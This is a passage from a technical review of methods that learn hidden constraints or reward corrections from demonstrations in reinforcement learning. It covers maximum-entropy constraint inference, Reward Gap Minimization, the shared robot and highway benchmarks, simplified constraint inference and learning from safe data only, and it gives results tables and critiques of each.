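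The algorithm can infer a ban only if every demonstration respects it. If one volunteer had stepped across a corner of the obstacle, the algorithm could not have banned that square, even if the other fifteen had avoided it. This requirement is a serious drawback with human data, because people make mistakes and the recordings that contain them may not be labelled. Scobee and Sastry hoped to relax it in later work.

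### Replacing the list of bans with a network

The algorithm must consider each state and action separately and know the probability of every transition, which is feasible on a small grid. A walking robot's joint angles and speeds vary continuously, so its states cannot be listed one by one. Anwar and colleagues keep the same objective but train a neural network, ζ, to give each state-action pair a value between 0 and 1, near 1 for permitted behaviour and near 0 for forbidden behaviour. The cost of a pair is 1 − ζ, and the score of a trajectory is the product of the ζ values at its steps.

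Training follows the usual loop of inverse constraint learning, alternating between constrained policy training and updates to the constraint. Each update changes the network's parameters in the direction

(average of ∇ log ζ over the demonstrations) − (average of ∇ log ζ over the policy's trajectories)

where ∇ log ζ is the direction that most increases the logarithm of a trajectory's score. The update raises the network's output for what the demonstrator does and lowers it for what the policy does. Where the demonstrator and the policy behave alike, the two averages cancel.

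A network trained this way could still forbid too much, so Anwar and colleagues add a term that favours outputs near 1. In a small world with two bridges, increasing the term's weight made the network forbid less, and at the highest weight it forbade nothing. The designer has to choose this weight, much as Scobee and Sastry had to choose a stopping threshold.

Training a new policy after every change to the network would be slow, so the algorithm reuses the latest policy's trajectories for up to ten network updates. It weights each step by the ratio of the network's new output to its old one to correct for the trajectories coming from a slightly outdated policy. If the correction becomes too large to trust, the algorithm trains a new policy early. In the two-bridge world, making several updates without these weights caused training to fail or led to low rewards.

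The method no longer needs the transition probabilities, only a simulator to try out policies in, but it still assumes a deterministic environment. If chance affected outcomes, the maximum entropy formula would assign lucky trajectories a higher probability because they earn more reward, as if the demonstrator could choose to be lucky. Liu and colleagues therefore list both methods under deterministic dynamics.

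The experiments also differ from the derivation, which includes a bonus for random behaviour to make the trained policy follow the maximum entropy model. In the published settings this bonus is zero for every task, so the policies that the algorithm compared with the demonstrations were closer to pure reward maximisers than the theory assumes.

### Laps, a cheetah and an ant

Anwar and colleagues report results on three tasks. In each, the demonstrations came from trained agents that already respected the hidden constraint, rather than from humans.

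| Task | Task reward | Hidden constraint | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LapGridWorld | 3 points for each move onto a marked square | No anticlockwise moves | 1, of 200 steps |
| HalfCheetah | Distance covered, in either direction | A wall on one side | 10, of 1,000 steps each |
| Ant | Distance covered, in any direction | A wall on one side | 45, of 500 steps each |

In LapGridWorld, the designer wants the agent to complete laps of a track on an 11 by 11 grid. The true reward is 12 points per lap, but the task reward gives points at marked squares to encourage progress. The agent can hack the task reward by stepping back and forth over one marked square, collecting points indefinitely. Banning anticlockwise moves prevents this, and the same task reward then leads the agent round the track.

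HalfCheetah is a two-legged simulated robot that runs in a vertical plane, and Ant is a four-legged one that can walk in any direction across a floor. Both come from a standard collection of simulated robots that are usually rewarded for moving forwards. Anwar and colleagues rewarded movement in any direction, so that moving towards the wall would also earn reward. HalfCheetah runs towards the wall more easily than away from it, so when trained only on the task reward, it heads straight for the forbidden area.

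As training progressed, the agents earned more true reward and broke the constraints less often. In the two-bridge world, the method matched the demonstrator's performance after a single demonstration. Scobee and Sastry's grid seemed to require far more demonstrations, but they counted how many harmless states were forbidden, while the two-bridge experiment measured performance. An agent can behave correctly on one task even if its network forbids many harmless states that the task never leads it to.

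### Moving the ant's constraint to other robots

A constraint network that forbids too much is more likely to cause problems when another agent uses it. Anwar and colleagues argue that many constraints belong to the environment and apply to every agent in it, as a speed limit applies to every vehicle. They took the network trained with Ant and imposed it on two other robots without further demonstrations.

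One was Ant-Broken, the same robot with the motors of two legs disabled. It had the same reward as Ant but had to find a new way to walk. The other was Point, a simple robot with no legs, which was rewarded for circling its starting position at a distance of 10 units. Point therefore differed from Ant in both body and task, and part of its circle lay beyond the wall.

The wall stayed in the same place and the learned constraint was kept fixed. Only the policy and the Lagrange multiplier λ were retrained from scratch. The constraint network could use only information common to the robots, mainly their position on the floor, because Point has no joints.

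Anwar and colleagues compared their network with two simpler ways of learning a constraint. One trains an ordinary classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's trajectories from those of an agent trained only on the task reward. The other adapts generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in which a classifier and a policy train against each other. The adapted version adds the logarithm of the classifier's output to the task reward, which heavily penalises behaviour unlike the demonstrations.

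With the full method's constraint, both robots rarely broke the rule and earned more reward than with either alternative. With the constraints from the classifier and the GAIL variant, both robots reached zero violations but earned less reward than a robot trained with no constraint, probably because those constraints forbade far more than crossing the wall. A robot that hardly moves will never cross a wall, so ranking the constraints by violations alone would have put the least useful ones first.

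The network from the full method also forbids more than it should. In an earlier test, Anwar and colleagues transferred a constraint from HalfCheetah to Walker2d, a two-legged walking robot, using only position as input. Walker2d never broke the constraint during training, even before it had learned to walk well. They attribute this to the network also forbidding positions close to the truly forbidden ones. Such a margin matters little beside a wall in an open space, but it could block a narrow doorway.

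In *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2025) repeated the Ant transfer test with ten random seeds and demonstrators they trained themselves. The constraint learned by Anwar and colleagues' method again transferred well, only slightly worse than the one learned by the new method, which is designed for environments with chance events. The GAIL variant did much worse on both reward and violations. Its reward was also low in the original test, but its safety record there was perfect, so that record seems to have depended on details of the implementation.

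Both tests used a wall in a fixed place. This constraint is easy to transfer because the network has to learn little more than which side of a line is forbidden, and the line is in the same position for every robot. Baert and colleagues note that most existing benchmarks use simple constraints on location, and call for harder constraints that depend on several objects or on the order of events. A rule such as "keep a safe distance from other vehicles" would be harder to transfer, because a safe distance for a light robot with good brakes could be too short for a heavy one.

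## Correcting corrupted rewards with one expert trajectory

A constraint can only forbid behaviour, so it helps little when the task reward favours the wrong behaviour everywhere. A correction term can raise rewards as well as lower them. *Mind the Gap* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) presents Reward Gap Minimization, a method for learning such a term. The method needs a large set of recorded behaviour, which may be poor, with a possibly wrong task reward for each step. It also needs a small number of demonstrations, often just one.

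The agent learns by offline reinforcement learning, which means it trains on recorded data without acting in the environment. This suits tasks where trial and error would be expensive or dangerous. The main difficulty is that the agent cannot check its estimate of an action's value if the data doesn't include that action, and if the estimate is too high, the agent will favour the action. Offline methods therefore keep the policy close to the recorded data or assume the worst about anything outside it.

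### Measuring the gap

Li, Hu and colleagues compare rewards by the behaviour they produce. The gap between a given reward and the true one is the divergence

D(ρ_given, ρ_true)

where ρ_given is the occupancy measure of the policy that cautious offline training produces from the given reward, and ρ_true is that of the optimal policy for the true reward. D can be any of a family of measures that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Nobody knows ρ_true, so the method substitutes ρ_E, the occupancy measure of the demonstrations.

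Only behaviour counts here, as in the definition of misspecification that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use. But because of the substitution, closing the gap means matching the demonstrator, including any habits unrelated to the task.

### Two levels of training

The corrected reward is r + g, where r is the task reward and g the correction term. The method solves one problem inside another:

- Upper level: choose g to minimise D(ρ, ρ_E), where ρ comes from the lower level.
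- Lower level: find the ρ that maximises (average of r + g under ρ) − α D(ρ, ρ_D).

Here ρ_D is the occupancy measure of the stored data, and α sets how cautious the policy is.

Suppose half the stored errands in the garden cross the flower bed, for a return of 7, and half take the path, for a return of 5. If the route is treated as a single choice and the divergence is Kullback–Leibler with α = 1, the lower level produces a policy that crosses 88 per cent of the time. The demonstrator never crosses, so the gap between the policy and the demonstration is large. A correction of −6 on the flowers cuts crossing to about 2 per cent. A bonus of 6 for the path would have the same effect, so the old ambiguity remains, and the method finds one of the many corrections that fit.

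Solving the two levels directly would mean training a new policy after every change to g and running it to see where it goes, which is impossible offline. Li, Hu and colleagues rewrite the lower level so that it needs only stored steps. It learns a function V that estimates the value of each state, and uses it to calculate the advantage of each stored action:

A(s, a) = r(s, a) + g(s, a) + γ × (expected V of the next state) − V(s)

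With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the ratio ρ/ρ_D is proportional to exp(A/α). Actions that look better than expected under the corrected reward get more weight, and the others get less. The final policy is trained by behaviour cloning on the stored data with these weights, so it learns only from actions already in the data.

A neural network called the discriminator estimates the matching ratio for the demonstrator, ρ_E/ρ_D, by learning to distinguish stored steps from demonstrated ones. Its ideal output is h = ρ_D/(ρ_D + ρ_E), so the ratio is 1/h − 1. An output of 0.2, for example, means that the step is four times as common in the demonstrations as in the stored data. The ratio measures only how typical a step is of the demonstrator, so a clumsy movement scores as high as a useful one if it is equally typical. The upper level then adjusts g to bring the policy's ratio as close as possible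 to the demonstrator's.

Taken to its limit, this would make the task reward irrelevant, because for any r, some g cancels it and reproduces the demonstrator. In practice, the task reward still has some influence because Li, Hu and colleagues restrict the correction. They rescale the task rewards to a standard deviation of 1, keep g between −3 and 3, and set its learning rate to a thousandth of V's.

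### Tests with flipped signs

The main tests use three simulated robots that earn reward for moving forwards: HalfCheetah, Walker2d and the one-legged Hopper. The stored data come from D4RL, a public collection of datasets for offline reinforcement learning. Each robot has four datasets:

- **Random:** a policy that acts at random.
- **Medium:** a policy about a third as good as the expert.
- **Medium-replay:** everything an agent did while training up to the medium level.
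- **Medium-expert:** an equal mixture of medium and expert behaviour.

The single demonstration was a 1,000-step run by a trained agent. Li, Hu and colleagues treated D4RL's reward as the true reward and corrupted the copy in the stored data. They flipped the sign of a randomly chosen half of the rewards in one version and of every reward in the other. On D4RL's scale, a random policy scores about 0 and the expert about 100. The table gives the published means over the 12 datasets. CQL, IQL and TD3+BC are standard offline methods that use the reward they are given without correcting it.

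| Method | True reward | Half flipped | All flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Gap Minimization | 54.1 | 52.0 | 41.9 |
| CQL | 60.5 | 35.5 | −0.3 |
| IQL | 59.8 | 32.0 | 14.0 |
| TD3+BC | 58.2 | 24.6 | 7.7 |

Behaviour cloning, which ignores the reward, scored 39.5 when trained on the stored data. Two of the published means for fully flipped rewards do not match the individual results, which average 44.4 for Reward Gap Minimization and 1.5 for CQL. Using these averages instead does not change the ranking.

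When the rewards were already correct, Reward Gap Minimization did worse on average than all three standard methods. On Hopper's medium-replay data, it scored 60.3, compared with 95.0 for CQL. A designer with good reason to trust her reward should probably use it without correction.

Averaging the three robots for each kind of data shows where the method helps:

| Stored data | Cloning | True reward | Half flipped | All flipped |
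|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.3 | 11.3 | 9.7 | 8.7 |
| Medium | 56.9 | 56.6 | 56.2 | 44.4 |
| Medium-replay | 26.9 | 48.1 | 48.5 | 40.1 |
| Medium-expert | 71.7 | 100.0 | 92.5 | 84.4 |

The method beats cloning when the data mix good and bad behaviour, because it can pick out the better part. Medium data contain little behaviour that is better than the rest, so the method does no better than cloning there, even with the true reward. Random data often contain nothing worth copying. On random HalfCheetah data, the method scored 0.2 under all three rewards, while CQL reached 20.0 with the true reward. Its scores on random Walker2d data never exceeded 8, and it learned much only on Hopper, where it scored between 21 and 30.

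More demonstrations eventually help. In a separate comparison, the mean was 51.4 with 10 expert trajectories, 56.5 with 40 and 70.6 with 80. HalfCheetah on random data rose from 0.2 to 40.4. The algorithm adds the demonstrations to the stored data, so part of the gain may come from having more good behaviour to copy.

### How much came from the data alone

Flipping the signs of a random half of the rewards makes the average reward for any given kind of step zero. The method still scored 52.0, about 2 points less than with the true reward. In another test, Li, Hu and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 10 to every reward, and its mean score was still 45.0. The corrupted rewards keep some information in both cases, because noise partly averages out and the correction term receives the size of each corrupted reward as an input. Even so, most of the score seems to come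 from the demonstration and the stored data, and little from the task reward.

Much of Reward Gap Minimization's performance under corrupted rewards may come from the stored data rather than the demonstration. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained several offline methods on D4RL data with deliberately wrong rewards. On the same 12 datasets, ATAC, a cautious method, averages about 48 with every reward negated and about 55 with every reward set to zero. Reward Gap Minimization, which uses a demonstration, averages 44.4 under fully flipped rewards.

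Li, Misra and colleagues explain this by how the recordings end. An episode stops when Hopper or Walker2d falls over, so a policy must keep the robot upright to stay within the recorded states, and in many of these datasets the longest runs are also the best. The comparison favours ATAC, because Li, Misra and colleagues removed the falls from the data and tuned its caution setting for each dataset using the true score, while Li, Hu and colleagues used one setting for 11 of the 12 datasets. But CQL averages about 28 with negated rewards in the *Survival Instinct* tests, compared with 1.5 earlier, so its collapse in the earlier tests depended a good deal on the set-up.

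HalfCheetah is a cleaner test because its episodes cannot end early from a fall, so all runs have the same length. On its medium-expert data with negated rewards, Reward Gap Minimization scored 78.4, while four of the five other methods that Li, Misra and colleagues tested scored between 38 and 42. The fifth, a decision transformer, scored 78.3 without a demonstration, so Reward Gap Minimization's high score does not by itself show that the demonstration helped. The decision transformer does not explicitly maximise reward and is mostly insensitive to it.

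*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) also found that many offline methods do surprisingly well on D4RL with zero or constant rewards. Performance with these rewards dropped significantly when the data covered many different behaviours, such as trips to random goals in a maze. Data like that would be a harder test of a correction term.

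Better evidence for the correction itself comes from a test in which Li, Hu and colleagues gave their corrected rewards to other offline methods. Those methods regained much of the performance they had lost with the half-flipped rewards, and on some datasets they did better than with the true reward. The data and the training method stayed the same, so the change in reward must explain the improvement. However, the new reward may work mainly by favouring steps that resemble the demonstrator's.

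### Flipped signs and forgotten flowers

If a designer forgets the flower bed, the reward is wrong only there. Flipping signs at random spreads errors everywhere, and they cancel out. If every sign is flipped, the robot gets the most reward by running backwards or falling over, which a designer would notice at once. An omission is harder to catch because the agent behaves sensibly until it reaches the flowers.

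One experiment used an 8-by-8 grid world, with 1,000 random walks as stored data and a single demonstration of a route to the goal. In one version, the reward was 10 at the goal and −10 on squares marked as fire, but some of the fires were false and lay in the demonstrator's way. The corrected reward removed the false penalties and still kept the agent away from the real fires. From most squares, including many that the demonstrator never visited, the agent could reach the goal just by always taking the step with the highest corrected reward.

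The demonstration could expose a false fire only where the demonstrator walked through it. Elsewhere, false and real fires would look the same. The reward's errors are also extra penalties rather than missing ones. Neither version of the grid world includes a hazard that the demonstrator avoids but the reward omits.

Wrong rewards arise more naturally when data are borrowed from another task. In one test, a four-legged robot had to learn to walk, partly from recordings of the same robot learning to run, which were labeled with rewards for running. Across six such task pairings, with one demonstration of the target task, Reward Gap Minimization averaged 667 out of a possible 1,000, compared with 495 for the better of two methods designed for sharing data between tasks. However, when the borrowed recordings were of jumping, Reward Gap Minimization did slightly worse than both methods.

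Only one set of tests used demonstrations from a person, who operated a robot arm to lift a cube or move a can. The success rates were 90.3 per cent for the cube and 66.7 per cent for the can, against 87.3 and 64.7 for the best alternatives. The task rewards in these tests were sparse, which slows learning but does not necessarily make them misspecified. In all these experiments, Li, Hu and colleagues scored the policy in the same environment where it learned the correction, so the results do not show whether the correction term would still work if the environment changed.

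### Other ways to build a correction

A designer can skip the learning and add a fixed bonus to the reward for each demonstrated action. *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses a bonus of 2 to help a simulated car escape from slow traffic. It used the same settings for training and testing. A fixed bonus can create the same loophole as the marked squares in LapGridWorld. In the garden, a bonus of 3 for every demonstrated step would let the robot gain 2 by stepping forwards along the path and lose only 1 by stepping back, for a net gain of 1 each time it repeated the two steps.

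Potential shaping avoids this problem because it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations via Temporal Behavior Tree-Guided Trajectory Repair* (2026) repairs flawed demonstrations to satisfy a formal specification of the task, then derives a potential function from them. In grid-world navigation and in tasks that require reaching a goal while avoiding obstacles, this method matched or beat rewards designed by experts, with significantly lower obstacle costs. But because standard potential shaping preserves the ranking of policies, it can only speed up learning, not repair a misspecified reward. The method also still requires someone to write the specification.

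*GRACE* (2025) replaces the whole reward with program code, which a language model writes from expert trajectories and then revises in response to specific failures. The algorithm keeps the best-scoring versions, trains a policy on the best one, and adds that policy's behaviour to the data for the next round. A designer can read the code and might notice that it only rewards resembling the demonstrator, which would be hard to spot in a neural network.

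*Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (Jang, Song and Park, 2023) infers an overall reward from demonstrations and splits it into a task reward and a remainder that acts as a soft constraint. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) uses human preferences to correct a starting reward, which can come from demonstrations.

A single trajectory from a human demonstrator may not be enough for any of these methods. Merker and colleagues note that people may underemphasise a feature because they have too much else to attend to or because it is physically hard to demonstrate. Their method detects such gaps from differences between demonstrations, so it needs at least two.

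## Comparing methods on shared robot and highway tasks

Scobee and Sastry, and later Anwar and colleagues, tested their methods in environments they set up themselves, so their results are hard to compare. In *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) ran four methods on the same seven tasks with the same demonstrations. Later researchers have reused several of these tasks.

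### Five robots and a highway

Five of the tasks use simulated robots, each with a hidden limit on its horizontal position. The half-cheetah, ant and walker earn reward for covering distance. They move backwards more easily than forwards, so their limit forbids positions below −3. The swimmer, which has three jointed segments, moves forwards more easily, so its limit forbids positions above 0.5.

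The fifth robot is a cart balancing a pole. It earns a reward of 0.1 per step at or to the right of the centre, rising to 1 per step once it is 0.01 units to the left. The rule forbids going more than 0.015 units to the left, so the best permitted behaviour is to balance the pole within the 0.005-unit strip between those two positions.

The two highway tasks use HighD, a set of drone recordings of traffic on German highways. Liu and colleagues cut the recordings into 3,041 short scenarios. The agent takes over one car and must reach its destination while the other cars follow their recorded paths. One task has a hidden speed limit of 40 metres per second (144 km/h), and the other has a hidden minimum gap of 20 metres to other cars. The agent must find out which of its 76 input measurements the rule concerns.

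These limits reflect what worked in the experiment more than what careful driving requires. At the average recorded speed of about 30 metres per second, a car covers 20 metres in two thirds of a second. Liu and colleagues also tried gaps of 40 and 60 metres, but even agents that knew the rule often drove off the road to keep their distance. Lower speed limits failed because many recorded cars were already exceeding them when the scenario began.

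The surrounding traffic comes from recorded human drivers, but the demonstrations come from agents trained with the true rule. Liu and colleagues discarded any run that broke it. If they had used the recorded drivers as demonstrators, they could not have checked the learned constraints against the true ones, because nobody knows exactly which limits those drivers observed.

### What the four methods scored

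Anwar and colleagues tested three of the four methods. MECL is their own constraint network, BC2L is the ordinary classifier, and GACL is the GAIL variant. The fourth method, VICRL, is new. For each state and action, it learns a probability distribution over how permissible the action is, instead of a single value. The agent has to satisfy constraints drawn from this distribution, which makes it cautious where the demonstrations leave it unclear whether an action is permissible.

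The table gives the feasible reward, meaning the reward earned before the first violation, followed by the share of runs with at least one violation.

| Task | GACL | BC2L | MECL | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 3,478 / 0% | 870 / 47% | 3,025 / 40% | 3,806 / 0% |
| Ant | 7,214 / 0% | 11,956 / 0% | 8,546 / 0% | 13,670 / 2% |
| Pendulum | 0.9 / 100% | 5.7 / 58% | 1.0 / 73% | 6.6 / 39% |
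| Walker | 28 / 0% | 49 / 0% | 127 / 19% | 93 / 7% |
| Swimmer | 578 / 42% | 142 / 84% | 64 / 88% | 191 / 59% |
| Highway speed | −19.3 / 14% | −0.3 / 33% | 1.0 / 31% | −0.9 / 24% |
| Highway gap | −17.0 / 19% | 3.8 / 33% | 2.2 / 41% | 4.6 / 31% |

VICRL earned the most feasible reward on four of the seven tasks, but no method was reliably safe. Every method broke the rule in the swimmer task in at least 42 per cent of runs. MECL exceeded the half-cheetah's limit in 40 per cent of runs, on a task much like one Anwar and colleagues had used themselves.

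On the highway, GACL had the fewest violations and by far the lowest reward, because its car often left the road. The rewards of the other three methods are too close to rank with confidence, given their standard deviations of 10 to 12. When Liu and colleagues imposed both highway rules at once, rewards fell considerably while violation rates stayed about the same.

### Noisy movements and careless demonstrators

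Randomness is a problem in theory for methods that assume a deterministic environment. To test how much it matters in practice, Liu and colleagues added random noise to every robot movement. The methods generally still worked until the noise reached a standard deviation of 0.1. Moderate noise reduced constraint violations for MECL and BC2L, apparently because it led them to learn stricter constraints.

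Rule-breaking demonstrations did more damage. Liu and colleagues made the demonstrators act at random some of the time, so that 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the trajectories contained a violation. On the half-cheetah, violations rose and feasible reward fell as the share of trajectories with violations grew, especially for GACL and BC2L. MECL deteriorated least, though it too did much worse at 80 per cent. This is still an improvement on Scobee and Sastry's method, in which one violation is enough to rule out the correct ban, whereas a network trained on averages can treat a rare violation as noise.

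However, random slips are probably easier to handle than systematic violations. A person in a hurry speeds where it saves time, so the violations would cluster where the rule matters most, and a learner could reasonably conclude that no rule applies there.

### Folding the multiplier into the cost

MECL has three nested parts. The innermost trains a policy, the next adjusts the Lagrange multiplier λ so that the policy respects the current constraint, and the outermost changes the constraint. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the middle part is unnecessary. Writing π_E for the demonstrator's policy, the three-level problem is

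max over c, max over λ ≥ 0, min over π of [J_{r−λc}(π_E) − J_{r−λc}(π)]

For a given cost function c and multiplier λ, the minimum selects the policy that scores best on r − λc. The bracket measures how far the demonstrator falls short of that policy. Its value is at most zero, and equals zero when the demonstrator is optimal. The two outer levels choose a penalty to bring this value as close to zero as possible.

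In the garden, let the cost c be 1 for crossing the flower bed. The demonstrator, who goes round, scores 5, and the best policy scores 5 or 7 − λ, whichever is larger. The bracket, which is the demonstrator's score minus the best policy's, is −2 at λ = 0, −1 at λ = 1, and 0 from λ = 2 upwards. Setting c = 1 with a multiplier λ = 3 gives the same result as c = 3 with λ = 1, because c and λ appear only as the product λc.

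Now suppose that whenever the learner may use a cost function c, it may also use every non-negative multiple of c. Mathematicians call such a set a cone. The two-level problem drops λ:

max over c, min over π of [J_{r−c}(π_E) − J_{r−c}(π)]

The proof that the two problems have the same optimal value takes two steps:

1. The three-level problem can always set λ = 1, so its value is at least as high as that of the two-level problem.
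2. For any c and λ in the three-level problem, λc is itself an allowed cost function, so the two-level problem can reach the same value by choosing it directly.

The constraint network of Anwar and colleagues does not meet this condition, because its costs lie between 0 and 1. A cost of at most 1 cannot outweigh the 2 points gained by crossing the flowers, so their method needs the multiplier. A network with unbounded output can learn a cost of 3 without a multiplier.

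The formula also no longer includes the threshold. The bracket depends only on the difference between the policy's cost and the demonstrator's, so the demonstrator's cost serves as the threshold.

The remaining problem is inverse reinforcement learning on part of the reward. The agent maximises r − c, the task reward plus a correction term g = −c that can only lower rewards. To show that standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithms solve this problem, Hugessen and colleagues must also swap the order of the maximum and the minimum. Their proof assumes that costs are weighted sums of fixed features and allows negative costs, which would be bonuses. Neural networks restricted to positive costs do not fit these assumptions, so experiments have to test whether the simpler method trains well.

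### Making the simpler method train

Hugessen and colleagues tried three changes to stabilise training.

An unbounded cost can grow until training breaks down, so the basic version clips costs to between 0 and 20 and rescales them during training. Clipping breaks the cone condition and gives the network no training signal where it takes effect. The alternative uses a softer lower limit at zero and penalizes the squared cost of demonstrated steps, which should have zero cost if the demonstrator is safe. Costs elsewhere can grow as large as necessary.

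A critic is a network that estimates the future return of an action. The task reward r stays fixed during training but the learned cost c keeps changing, so a single critic for r − c has to keep relearning both. With separate critics for r and c, the agent chooses actions by estimated future reward minus estimated future cost.

Periodically resetting a network's last layer makes it easier to retrain. Networks trained for a long time on one objective often adapt poorly to a new one. Here the early cost function is mostly wrong, and the policy may get stuck ignoring the rule. The version with separate critics resets only the cost critic, since the reward critic has nothing to unlearn.

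The new way of bounding the cost brought most of the improvement, especially on the walker. The other two changes helped only when combined, slightly on average and noticeably on the pendulum and half-cheetah, though results varied a lot between runs.

Hugessen and colleagues compared their simpler method with MECL and GACL on the five robots. Averaged over the robots, the version with all three changes earned significantly more feasible reward than MECL and had significantly fewer violations on three of four summary statistics. On three robots, at least one version of their method clearly beat MECL on reward with a comparable violation rate. On the other two, the confidence intervals overlapped for both reward and violation rate. Their method was therefore not clearly worse than MECL on any robot, although counting the best of several versions on each robot favors it.

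The two methods also used different reinforcement learning algorithms to train their policies, which may explain part of the gap. Hugessen and colleagues tried to run MECL with their own algorithm, but none of the six settings they tried worked well on all the robots. They conclude that the simpler approach is competitive but do not claim that it is always better.

They also repeated the half-cheetah test with rule-breaking demonstrations. Both their method and MECL kept violations near zero, even when 80 per cent of the demonstrated trajectories contained a violation. Their method earned significantly more reward than MECL only when 20 per cent did. MECL looks better here than in the original benchmark, but the summary statistic used in this test excludes the best and worst quarters of the results, so an occasional failed run may not affect it.

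A follow-up project, *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, tried the method on a small driving robot, using demonstrations from a scripted controller. An agent rewarded only for speed drove well but strayed out of its lane. Adding the learned cost nearly doubled its time in the correct lane on the larger of two simulated tracks. Agents trained on a hand-designed reward, or on a reward learned entirely from demonstrations, stayed in lane but barely moved. These results support keeping the known task reward and learning only the missing part.

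### Demonstrations from a person at a keyboard

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, tested several of these methods on human demonstrations. A person steered simulated robots by keyboard through four tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a public collection of safety tests, and recorded 40 violation-free trajectories per task.

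Their own method, SafeQIL, judges individual steps instead of inferring a constraint. They object that MECL and VICRL multiply together the values of a trajectory's steps, so one doubtful step marks the whole trajectory as unsafe and the agent gets no credit for returning to safety. In SafeQIL, a discriminator estimates the probability φ(s) that a state comes from the demonstrations. When φ(s) is high, the agent learns mainly from the task reward. When φ(s) is low, the agent mainly receives a penalty of log φ(s), which is about −0.7 when φ is 0.5 and −4.6 when φ is 0.01. SafeQIL also discourages the agent from valuing a state with low φ(s) more highly than a similar demonstrated state.

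The table gives average reward followed by average safety cost. "Reward only" is an agent trained on the task reward with no demonstrations, and "Imitation" learns from the demonstrations with no task reward.

| Task | Reward only | SafeQIL | VICRL | Imitation | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals | 27.5 / 49 | 5.3 / 34 | 21.9 / 63 | 7.2 / 45 | 11.4 / 0 |
| Circle within boundaries | 58.8 / 392 | 27.1 / 29 | 26.3 / 5 | 11.9 / 34 | 24.3 / 0 |
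| Press buttons | 19.5 / 299 | −3.8 / 70 | −14.1 / 35 | 0.1 / 98 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Push an object | 1.5 / 245 | −0.6 / 57 | −9.1 / 56 | 0.8 / 88 | 7.5 / 0 |

SafeQIL had a lower cost than the reward-only agent on every task, and than Anwar and colleagues' method in both configurations tested. VICRL was best on the circling task, which has the simplest rule, but on the goal task it was less safe than the reward-only agent, which ignored safety.

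None of the methods comes close to the person's performance on the two hardest tasks. On the button task, SafeQIL earns a reward of −3.8, while a person earns 14.1 without breaking a rule. Papadopoulos and Vouros credit SafeQIL with avoiding VICRL's collapse on this task, but its result is also a failure. They tuned the methods for the best balance between reward and true safety cost, but a designer who does not know the rule could not measure that cost.

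More human demonstrations did not reliably help. On the pushing task, SafeQIL's cost went from 57 to 58 with 80 demonstrations, 100 with 160 and 77 with 320. Papadopoulos and Vouros report that most methods generally got worse with more demonstrations. They suggest that the person's strategy drifted between recording sessions, so that the demonstrations showed conflicting actions in similar situations, but they did not test this explanation. On the goal task, however, SafeQIL's reward rose from 5.3 with 40 demonstrations to 11.3 with 160, at the same average cost.

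### Learning a constraint from safe data alone

All the methods so far let the agent try out behaviour while it learns the constraint, which can be dangerous outside a simulator. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) describes a method that learns the constraint from safe demonstrations only. It builds on Glen Chou's earlier idea of looking for constraints along routes with higher reward.

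The method, CF-KKT, first trains a model of the robot's movements on the demonstrations. It then takes 24 consecutive demonstrated steps, randomly changes the actions in 64 ways, and uses the model to predict the outcomes. If a variation has a higher predicted reward than the demonstrated actions, counting the estimated reward after the 24 steps, the method classifies it as breaking the rule. With a perfect model and an optimal demonstrator, this classification would always be correct. In tests on five robot tasks, between 92 and 100 per cent of the variations it selected contained a real violation.

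The constraint network learns to give these variations high values. On the demonstrations themselves, it learns from a simplified form of the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which hold at the best solution to a constrained problem. Roughly, if the demonstrator could gain reward by shifting slightly in some direction but does not, a constraint must be blocking that direction. Using these conditions requires a known task reward whose slope the algorithm can calculate.

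Zhang and colleagues compared CF-KKT with ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learns from stored data but needs 200,000 additional steps of possibly unsafe behaviour. CF-KKT reduced violations by 35 to 97 per cent on all five robot tasks and earned more reward on two of them. However, it avoids unsafe data only when learning the constraint. The experiments still used the unsafe recordings, filtered by the learned constraint, to train the final policies.

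A related procedure can recover a rule's one missing number from a single trajectory when the form of the rule is known. It estimated the limit as −2.98 for the half-cheetah and −2.05 for the ant on demonstrations from the Liu and colleagues benchmark, where the true value is −3 for both.

### Recovering the rule or copying the route

The shared benchmark tests the agent in the same setting where the demonstrator was recorded, with the limit in the same place, so a network could score well by forbidding nearly everything the demonstrator had not done. To check for this, Liu and colleagues compared the learned constraints directly with the true ones on four small grids. Most methods produced policies that closely matched the demonstrator's, but their learned constraints differed greatly from the true ones and usually forbade too much.

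The pendulum task comes closest to testing whether a method has found the exact limit, because the reward lies right beside that limit. A cart that stayed in the permitted strip for all 100 steps would earn about 100, but the best method in the original benchmark averaged 6.6. Poor constraints are not the only reason for the low scores, since balancing in such a narrow strip is itself difficult.

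Zhang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. In four simulated mazes, they measured the overlap between the learned and true forbidden areas, where 1 is a perfect match. CF-KKT averaged 0.71 and ICSDICE 0.43. For the robots, they calculated how often the network rates a forbidden state as worse than a permitted one, a measure on which guessing would score 0.5.

| Robot and hidden rule | Violating steps per 1,000, ICSDICE | Violating steps per 1,000, CF-KKT | Ranking score, CF-KKT |
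|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 | 0.83 |
| Ant, joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 | 0.62 |
| Hopper, foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 | 0.60 |
| Half-cheetah, position | 83.0 | 54.3 | 0.99 |
| Walker, forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 | 0.71 |

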